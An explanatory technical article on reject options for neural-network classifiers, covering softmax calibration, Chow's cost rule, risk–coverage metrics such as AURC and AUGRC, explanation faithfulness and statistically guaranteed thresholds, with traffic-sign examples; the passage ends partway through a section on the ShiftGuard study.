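# Accepting or rejecting a neural network's individual predictions: the reject option, uncertainty estimates and explanation checks

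## Background: classifiers, confidence and explanations

A neural network that classifies traffic signs assigns each small camera image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80". It does this even when a sticker half covers the sign, or when the camera software has cropped a patch of hedge by mistake. Before a car brakes because of a label, the system needs a second rule for whether the label is good enough to act on. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, built a small system of this kind for 43 classes of German signs. One part of their network assigns the class. Other parts predict properties that a person can name, such as the main colour, the shape and the symbol, and a separate rule accepts or rejects the class depending on whether those properties fit it.

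Researchers call this second step a reject option, or abstention. It lets the classifier return no answer instead of a class. The idea is much older than deep learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, cites studies by Chow and by Hellman from 1970. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. A hospital system would typically pass the case to a doctor, which is known as deferral.

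The rule needs something to go on. Most systems use the network's own confidence, and some use the explanation that accompanies the prediction.

### From image to confidence

A deep classifier passes the image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, the layers produce feature maps: grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern occurs at each position. The last layer of the network condenses all this into one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the prediction. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

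$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The largest $p_k$ usually serves as the network's confidence. If the network computes logits of 4, 3 and 0 for a sign, their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the first row below. The other two rows show the results after halving and doubling the logits.

| | Speed limit 30 | Speed limit 80 | Stop |
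|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 4, 3, 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Logits 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Logits 8, 6, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The prediction is "speed limit 30" every time, but the confidence is 57%, 72% or 88% depending only on the scale of the logits. At most one of those figures can match how often the network is right about signs like this one. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect, because the result depends only on the differences between them, so logits of −6, −7 and −10 also give 72%. The formula always makes the confidences for the listed classes sum to one, even for the patch of hedge.

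Why would the scale come out wrong? Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point to the training procedure. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by pushing those probabilities closer to one, which amounts to stretching the logits. The standard that such a network misses is calibration. A classifier with prediction $\hat{Y}$, confidence $\hat{P}$ and true label $Y$ is perfectly calibrated if

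$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

so that 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained showed an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. They then divided all its logits by a single constant, fitted on held-out images, and the gap shrank to 1.3 points. Not one predicted class changed. This repair goes by the name of temperature scaling.

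Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that more recent image models are underconfident on familiar data, so the lesson many people took from that work, that neural networks are overconfident, no longer holds for all networks. One of the recent models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images in the ImageNet benchmark correctly but was generally underconfident, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but had a gap of only 3.8 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Their raw similarity scores turn into nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Raw confidence can therefore be too high or too low, and finding out which requires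 labelled data.

Calibration is not enough to decide which individual predictions to reject, because it is a property of groups of predictions. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which images to reject. The definition of calibration also assumes that each input has one right label, which is doubtful for a badly blurred sign that competent people read differently. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard calibration methods all make this assumption.

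### The reject option, formally

A classifier with a reject option has three components: a classifier $f$, a score $\kappa$ that is higher for predictions that look more reliable, and a threshold $\tau$. For an input $x$ it returns

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no answer} & \text{if } \kappa(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied this scheme to deep networks, with the largest softmax value as one choice of score. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same score. With $\tau = 0.8$, the scheme gives no answer for the sign in the first row of the table. If the logits are doubled, the same prediction scores 0.88 and is accepted, so a threshold chosen for one network cannot be assumed to work for another.

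That sensitivity is less damaging than it sounds because, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, a score for rejection only has to rank predictions from more to less reliable. If it ranks them well, someone can choose a threshold on labelled data even though every value is wrong as a probability. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs whose prediction the system accepts. The next section covers how to trade lost coverage against errors.

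The definition allows $\kappa$ to come from sources other than the softmax, such as a method for estimating uncertainty or a check on an explanation. The traffic-sign rule also fits the definition, with $\kappa$ equal to 1 when the predicted properties single out the predicted class and 0 otherwise. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 76 papers on rejection in neural networks and found that most of them add the score and the threshold to an already trained network. The alternative is to train prediction and rejection together, for instance by giving the network an extra "reject" class.

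### Three grounds for rejection

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a model is likely to be wrong.

The first is ambiguity. At long range a 30 and an 80 can produce almost the same few pixels, and no classifier can separate them from the image alone. More training data does not help, because the information is missing from the input. More data also does not help when the chosen type of model is too simple for the true boundary between the classes, for example if a straight line has to separate two classes that a curve divides. Hendrickx and colleagues count this as ambiguity too.

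Novelty is a different problem, in which the input lies far from anything in the training data and the model has to extrapolate. This can happen because the training set never covered the situation, a sensor broke, conditions drifted after training, or somebody constructed the input to mislead the classifier. A system can test for novelty without using the classifier, by measuring how far the input lies from the training examples, but it cannot detect ambiguity that way. Ambiguity between two classes often produces two close logits, whereas a novel input can produce one logit well above the rest.

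In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should also abstain when it cannot give a satisfactory explanation. Their system returns a prediction together with its explanation, or neither, and the score $\kappa$ estimates the quality of the explanation. They argue that rules for ambiguity and novelty will miss some of these cases because of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not the reason the label is correct. If every training photograph of a construction-site sign had an orange barrier behind it, a network could use the barrier alone to label such photographs correctly and with high confidence, and these photographs would be neither ambiguous nor novel.

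Under this proposal, a rejection no longer always means that the prediction is likely to be wrong. Ambiguity and novelty are grounds for rejection because they make an error likely, but a correct prediction can also have a poor explanation. Rejecting predictions with poor explanations therefore gives up some correct answers in order to keep answers with acceptable reasons. Whether explanation quality also helps to find errors is a disputed empirical question.

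### Kinds of explanation

Many checks use an attribution map, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. For images, people also call it a heatmap or saliency map. Three methods of computing attribution maps appear repeatedly throughout the literature.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works inside a convolutional network. The method measures how much the logit of the chosen class would change with each value in the last convolutional feature maps, and averages these gradients over each map to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, which software enlarges and lays over the picture. For the VGG network, a standard image classifier of the time, the grid has 14 by 14 cells.

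LIME does not need access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches, and record the model's output for each altered copy. They fit a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

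*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, credits each feature with the resulting change, and averages that credit over all possible orders. Suppose the average probability of "stop" is 0.20, and that it is 0.30 when we know only that the sign is red, 0.60 when we know only that it is octagonal, and 0.95 when we know both. Red adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.225. The octagonal shape adds 0.40 or 0.65, so its value is 0.525. The two values sum to 0.75, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.95. With many features there are too many combinations to compute, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

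Predicted attributes are a second kind of explanation. An attribute is a nameable property such as "triangular" or "red border", and extra outputs of the network learn to predict it from labelled examples. Kronenberger and Haselhoff predict colours from the features after the second convolutional layer, shapes after the third, and digits and symbols after the fourth, reasoning that more complicated properties need deeper features.

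A system can also explain a prediction by showing similar training examples. It stores the features that a late layer of the network computes for every training image, finds the images whose features are closest to those of the new input, and displays them with their labels. If the network predicts "speed limit 30" but the nearest neighbours are mostly labelled "speed limit 80", that is a reason to doubt the prediction.

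### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that are often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility in this sense does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct.

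A deliberately bad classifier by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal. LIME highlighted the snow, which accurately explained the predictions even though snow is a terrible reason for calling an animal a wolf. Eight of the ten predictions selected to show to participants were still correct, because snow and wolves went together in those pictures.

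The reverse case is harder to notice. A driving instructor explaining why a sign warns of wild animals will mention a triangle, a red border and a leaping deer. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) computed attribution maps for sign-recognition networks and found that they concentrated on the pictogram, covered the border only sometimes, and gave little evidence that the shape helped. If an attribute output attached to such a network reported "triangular, red border, deer", the description would be true of the sign, but the shape and border might have had almost no influence on the label. The maps are explanations too, so this reading of the networks is only as good as the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg give a purer example from language processing, in which a separate text generator that learns from human-written reasons will produce reasons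 that sound human but may have no connection to the classifier it is supposed to explain.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone who could would already have to know how the model works, and so would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to intervene on the model or the input. One test erases the parts that an explanation marks as important and records whether the prediction changes. Another replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from that test in 2018 that a method that gives the same output for the randomised model explains nothing about the original, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates their conclusion. Few methods would pass every such test on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating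 faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and even between single inputs.

They also describe an invented system whose heatmaps are entirely unfaithful but still help users decide which predictions to accept or reject. The heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who trusts the sensible-looking heatmaps will make better decisions, and a reject option that discarded every prediction with highlighted punctuation would remove all the errors.

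## When to reject, and how much coverage it costs

A reject option needs a threshold, which determines how many correct answers the system gives up for each error it avoids. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out the classic way to set it in 1957, for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. The machines could reject characters made ambiguous by worn print or noise in the reading device. Chow assigned a weight to each kind of error, to rejections and to correct answers, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), an anthology edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints the paper.

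### Chow's rule

In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that class $k$ is the right one for input $x$. A system that answers $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, so that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, whose probability we can write as $p_{\max}(x)$. A rejection costs $c$ whatever the true class is. Accepting is at least as cheap as rejecting when

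$$1 - p_{\max}(x) \le c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p_{\max}(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

The average loss over many inputs is the average of the losses from the individual decisions. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each input therefore gives the lowest average loss that any rule using the same probabilities can achieve.

With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. Accepting a prediction with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 cost of rejecting it, so the system should accept. At 0.7, the expected cost of accepting is 0.3, so the system should reject. Accepting 100 predictions with probability 0.7 would produce about 30 errors, for a total cost of about 30. Rejecting them all would reduce the total cost to 20, but about 70 of the rejected answers would have been correct.

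The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong answer costs 500 euros and a manual check costs 25, then $c$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system with $c$ above 0.5 should accept every prediction.

Chow's 1970 paper connected the error rate to the rejection rate. If we lower $c$ slightly, the system also rejects predictions it only just accepted before, and a share $c$ of those would have been wrong. Around $c = 0.2$, ten more rejections remove about two errors. If the probabilities are right, we can add up these steps over all thresholds to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates, without any labelled examples.

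### When the probabilities or the costs are wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's papers cover the case where the underlying distributions are fully known, whereas a neural network provides only estimates. If errors in those estimates don't change the ranking of predictions by confidence, adjusting the threshold reproduces Chow's decisions.

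Errors that differ between classes are more of a problem. Suppose a network's scores are 10 percentage points too high for "stop" and 5 too low for "speed limit 30". A "stop" with a score of 0.85 is then right 75% of the time, and at $c = 0.2$ the system should reject it. A "speed limit 30" with a score of 0.77 is right 82% of the time, and the system should accept it. No single threshold can reject the first and accept the second, because the first has the higher score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the classes. Here, thresholds of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.75 for "speed limit 30" would give the right decision for both signs. Separate thresholds cannot correct errors that vary from image to image within one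 class. Fitting each threshold also requires labelled examples of that class, which may be scarce for a rare sign.

The simple rule also assumes that all errors cost the same, but reading a 30 as an 80 is more dangerous than the reverse. Chow's approach can handle this if someone can specify the costs. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, write the general rule as two steps: find the answer with the lowest expected cost, then accept it if that cost does not exceed the cost of rejection. Suppose the dangerous mistake costs 1 and the other 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.7 for "80" and 0.3 for "30". Answering "80" has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while answering "30" has an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With $c = 0.2$, the simple rule would reject this sign, but under the general rule the system should accept and answer "30", even though "80" is more than twice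 as likely.

The cost of a rejection may be harder to estimate than the cost of an error. Estienne and colleagues note that it can differ between applications, users and even single cases. Handing control back to a driver does little harm on an empty road, but half a second before a junction it may be worse than a wrong label. In a hospital, the fifth referral of the morning takes a doctor a few minutes, but the hundredth may have to wait until the next day. The doctor can also be wrong, so the cost depends on the skill of whoever takes over. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought meaningful costs were hard to obtain in many applications, and gave the disengagement of an autopilot as their example.

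Lenders judge a credit-scoring model by how well its scores rank all applicants from safe to risky, so a single error has no penalty of its own. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) presents a reject option for models judged this way. It withholds a band of scores, aiming to make the ranking of the remaining applicants as accurate as possible.

### Fixing the coverage or the risk instead

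Because of these difficulties, many designers start from a requirement on the results and leave the costs unstated. This takes two quantities, which El-Yaniv and Wiener defined for selective classifiers in general. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts the prediction for $x$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are

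$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Selective risk $R$ is the error rate among accepted predictions. The expected cost in Chow's formulation is $R\phi + c(1 - \phi)$, where $\phi$ is coverage and $c$ is the cost of rejecting a prediction.

One option is to cap the selective risk and maximize coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a system that should answer as often as it can while keeping its error rate at or below 2%. The reverse option is to set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Chow's 1957 paper already offered a version of this, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, as an alternative to using costs.

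A rejection threshold can be chosen to meet a target coverage or a maximum risk, depending on the application. A clinic whose doctors can review 30 of every 100 scans needs a coverage of 70%, while a supplier whose contract sets an error limit needs a maximum risk. Coverage depends only on the scores, so a threshold for 70% coverage can be set on unlabelled images by rejecting the 30% with the lowest scores. Setting a threshold for a maximum risk requires labelled images, and a threshold that meets the limit on one labelled sample may exceed it on new inputs unless it has a statistical guarantee.

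Either target still implies a cost. If the true probabilities are known, all three formulations accept predictions in order of $p_{\max}$ and differ only in where they stop. Pugnana and Ruggieri credit Franc and Průša with establishing in 2019 that the cost-based and bounded-improvement models are equivalent. We can read an implied cost off real results too. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 93.5% of the images correctly. They then tried several thresholds on the softmax confidence:

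| Coverage | Selective risk | Errors accepted per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 65 |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 47 |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 13 |
| 78.6% | 0.9% | 7 |

Lowering coverage from 100% to 96% rejects 40 of every 1,000 images and removes about 18 errors, or roughly two rejections per error avoided. Lowering it from 84.7% to 78.6% rejects another 61 images but removes only about five more errors, or about eleven rejections per error avoided. A designer who takes this last step is treating a rejection as at most about one eleventh as bad as an error. A designer who thinks rejections are worse than that should accept more predictions, whatever the original target was.

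### The risk–coverage curve

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. At one end, the system accepts every input, and its risk is the ordinary error rate. At the other end, El-Yaniv and Wiener place "perfect learning", the largest coverage at which the system is certain to make no errors. Coverage matters here because a system can always avoid errors by rejecting every input.

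A system can guarantee that every answer it gives is right if one of its candidate classifiers is perfect, which is a strong assumption. The system keeps every candidate that classifies all training examples correctly, and answers only when all of these agree. The perfect classifier is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. With a finite number of candidates, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows. With infinitely many, it can fall to zero. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, some data distributions force any system with this guarantee to reject everything. The assumption also excludes ambiguous inputs, such as a distant speed-limit sign that could be either a 30 or an 80. For real networks, we have to measure how the error rate changes with coverage.

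To see how the curve can behave, suppose a network makes ten predictions, which we sort from highest to lowest confidence, and those at ranks 4, 8 and 10 are wrong. We then lower the threshold in steps, accepting one more prediction each time.

| Rank of the last accepted prediction | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
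| 2 | yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | no | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | yes | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | yes | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | no | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | yes | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Rejecting the three least confident predictions lowers the risk from 30% to 14%. Rejecting three more raises it to 25%, because those three were correct and the one remaining error is now among four accepted predictions instead of seven.

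So raising the threshold does not always make the accepted predictions more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising it never lowers their accuracy. For any two thresholds, the predictions that score between them must be correct no more often, on average, than those that score above both. This follows because the accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups. In the example, all the predictions at ranks 5 to 7 are correct, but only 75% of those at ranks 1 to 4 are, so rejecting ranks 5 to 7 lowers the accuracy.

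With ten predictions, such a reversal can easily be chance, and even on large test sets the curve fluctuates at low coverage, where few predictions remain. Reversals can also be systematic. Doku tested on film ratings from a later period than the training data. Using the number of past observations as the confidence score produced three reversals, as many as rejecting at random. Using disagreement between several models, or features that reflect how recent the data are, reduced this to one or two. Doku recommends checking for reversals on held-out data before deploying a threshold.

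The same caution applies to costs. At $c = 0.2$, accepting only the top three predictions in the example gives the lowest average cost, 0.14 per input. At $c = 0.3$, accepting the top seven gives the lowest average cost, 0.19. No value of $c$ makes 40% coverage the lowest-cost choice, because accepting the next three predictions adds no errors and saves three rejections.

### Error AUROC and the area under the curve

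Researchers who compare confidence scores usually want one number instead of a curve. Error AUROC is one such number, and it measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has seven correct and three wrong predictions, which makes 21 correct-wrong pairs. The error at rank 4 has three correct predictions above it, the error at rank 8 has six and the error at rank 10 has seven. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order, and error AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76.

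Error AUROC doesn't measure how often a network is wrong. A network that is wrong on 3% of its inputs and one that is wrong on 30% can both have an error AUROC of 0.76.

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, takes accuracy into account. For a finite test set, it is the average of the selective risks at all coverages. Here the ten values average 0.153, and lower is better. The average doesn't show where on the curve the errors are. It weights the risks at 10% and 90% coverage equally, even if nobody would run the system at 10%.

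AURC also favours classifiers that are accurate to begin with, a point that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) repeats from earlier work. The paper compares each classifier with the best possible ranking of its own predictions. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking has no errors up to a coverage of $a$, after which only errors are left to accept. If all three errors in the example were ranked last, the selective risks would be zero up to 70% coverage and then 12.5%, 22% and 30%, for an AURC of 0.065. A classifier that is 95% accurate but has random confidence scores has an expected risk of 5% at every coverage, so its AURC is about 0.05. This is better than the AURC of a perfect ranking of the less accurate classifier's predictions, even though the random scores are useless for rejection.

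Subtracting the AURC of the perfect ranking leaves 0.088 in the example. This difference does not isolate the ranking either, because it still depends on accuracy, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*.

### What AUGRC changes

Traub and colleagues trace the trouble to the denominator of the selective risk. An error at rank 1 appears in the risk at every coverage, first as one error out of one, then as one out of two, and so on. In a test set of $N$ predictions, an error at rank $r$ adds

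$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to AURC. With 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 counts about 14 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also treats AURC as an ordinary error rate with unequal weights, and uses estimates of it as a training objective. Fine-tuning networks on those estimates together with the usual loss lowered AURC compared with the usual loss alone.

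AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse, because it weights errors so unevenly. Confident errors get the most weight, which may sound desirable since a reject option will miss them. Consider one classifier with two errors in ten predictions, at ranks 1 and 10 (with rank 1 the most confident), and another with three errors, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. The first is more accurate (80% against 70%) and has the higher error AUROC (0.50 against 0.43). Yet its AURC is 0.303, worse than the second's 0.259, almost entirely because of the error at rank 1.

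Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones. The last column of the ten-prediction table shows it. Unlike selective risk, it can never rise when the system rejects more. The area under this curve is the AUGRC, and it depends on accuracy $a$ and error AUROC in a simple way:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2.$$

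For the ten predictions this is 5/21 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.095, which is the probability that a randomly drawn prediction is wrong and still ranks above a second randomly drawn one. Improving either accuracy or ranking while the other stays fixed always lowers this value. An error at the very top now counts about twice as much as an error in the middle. In the comparison of the two classifiers above, the more accurate one now has the lower AUGRC, as it should, at 0.100 against 0.165.

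Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three scores changed when they switched from AURC to AUGRC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. A handful of confident errors by its competitor, out of 446 in total, caused this. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had penalised the better system partly for mistakes in the test set.

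AUGRC still averages over coverages that nobody will use, and Traub and colleagues suggest computing it over a limited range when some coverages are irrelevant. It also doesn't measure whether the scores are right as probabilities, because it depends only on their order. AURC has the same limitation, which Estienne and colleagues consider a major flaw. Their alternative, ECUAS$_n$, averages Chow's cost over a range of rejection costs, and $n$ sets how much weight the low ones get. Let $u$ be one minus the stated confidence. With many classes and $n = 0$, the penalty is $u$ for a correct prediction and $u - \ln u$ for a wrong one. A wrong prediction therefore has a penalty of 2.40 at 90% confidence and 4.62 at 99%. With $n = 1$, these penalties are 1.81 and 1.98. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n = 0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

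Traub and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately leave out calibration because they think it distracts from ranking. That suits a company that fits one threshold on its own labelled data. But if each user applies Chow's rule with their own rejection cost, the scores have to be calibrated probabilities.

### Choosing which classifier to deploy

A classifier with a worse ranking can still be the better one to use. If a retrained network gets ranks 8 and 10 right in the earlier example of ten predictions, and nothing else changes, it makes one error instead of three. Its selective risk is the same up to 70% coverage and lower after that, so it is at least as good at every threshold. But its error AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.33, which is worse than random. The two low-confidence errors that disappeared had accounted for most of the correctly ordered pairs. The remaining error is the confident one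 at rank 4, and only three of the nine correct predictions rank above it.

The table compares the original and retrained networks with a third, which makes three errors but ranks them below all its correct predictions. The last two rows give each network's average cost per input at its best threshold.

| | Original (errors at 4, 8, 10) | Retrained (error at 4) | Perfect ranking (errors at 8, 9, 10) |
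|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Error AUROC | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.110 | 0.065 |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Cost if $c = 0.2$ | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Cost if $c = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The network with the perfect ranking has the best error AUROC, AURC and AUGRC. It also has the lowest total cost when a rejection costs 0.2, because it can reject its three errors and nothing else. When a rejection costs 0.5, the retrained network has the lower total cost, because it accepts everything and makes only one error. Their total costs are equal at $c = 1/3$, where three rejections cost as much as one error. None of the three summary measures shows this crossover, so anyone who knows the cost of a rejection, or the coverage the system will run at, should compare the candidates at that cost or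 coverage.

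## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a supplier promises that fewer than 1% of the sign predictions its software accepts are wrong. Its engineers pick a threshold, run the network on labelled images kept out of training, and see it accept 100 predictions, all correct, so the observed selective risk is zero. This sample is too small to support the promise, because a network that is wrong on 2% of its accepted predictions would also get 100 in a row right about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

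### How many correct predictions it takes

If the true selective risk is $r$, the chance that $m$ accepted predictions are all correct is $(1-r)^m$. For $r = 1\%$, this chance drops below 5% when $m$ reaches 299, and it is even lower for higher risks. So after 299 accepted predictions without an error, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

Most samples contain some errors. With $k$ errors among $m$ accepted predictions, the upper bound $U$ is the risk at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly $\delta$, the chance of being misled that the engineers will tolerate:

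$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, U^{j} (1-U)^{m-j} = \delta$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. With $\delta$ = 0.05, certifying a risk below 1% requires 473 accepted predictions if one is wrong and 628 if two are wrong.

The number of predictions needed to guarantee a low error rate depends heavily on the choice of bound. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares the Clopper–Pearson bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on averages. Both are valid, but by the paper's formula Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 error-free predictions where Clopper–Pearson requires 299.

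### Searching for the threshold

All this assumes that the engineers chose the threshold before looking at the labels. In practice, people often try many thresholds on the labelled sample and keep the one that accepts the most predictions while the observed error rate stays within the limit. This favours thresholds whose error rate on that sample was low by chance. In simulations with 200 labelled examples and a 5% limit, Zhou and Wang found that thresholds chosen this way gave error rates above the limit on new data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

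Computing an upper bound for each threshold only partly solves this. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidate thresholds, so that the chances add up to no more than 5%. With 20 thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 1% then requires 597 error-free predictions instead of 299.

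The correction is often stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same predictions and their bounds tend to be wrong together. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), describes a less strict method. The engineers start at a strict threshold, lower it step by step, and stop before the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. They can end up at an unsafe threshold only if the bound for the first unsafe one they test is within the limit. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, so they can use the full $\delta$ at every step. The starting threshold has to accept enough predictions for its bound to be within the limit, or the search ends immediately.

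Geifman and El-Yaniv used a faster search in their 2017 paper. Their procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk, a value for $\delta$ and $m$ labelled examples:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the accepted examples and compute the binomial bound, with $\delta$ divided by the number of steps in the whole search.
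4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more. Otherwise try a higher one. Each trial halves the range that is left.
5. After about $\log_2 m$ trials, return the last threshold together with its bound.

With 25,000 examples the search takes 15 steps, so $\delta$ has to be split 15 ways instead of 25,000.

They applied this to ImageNet with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using half of the validation images to set the threshold and the other half to test it. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. For a target error rate of 2% and $\delta$ = 0.001, the system accepted 59% of the test images and was wrong on 1.9% of those. In 2017, they called this guarantee unprecedented. When only the top class counted, the system accepted 26% of the images for the same target.

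### ShiftGuard: what a small labelled sample can certify

Labelled images are often much scarcer than that. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested how much coverage a small sample can certify, and whether a more elaborate confidence score helps. The classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images.

The study compared five scores. Three were single signals: the largest softmax value; entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes; and feature distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for its predicted class. The other two came from small logistic regressions, one combining the softmax value and entropy and the other combining all three signals.

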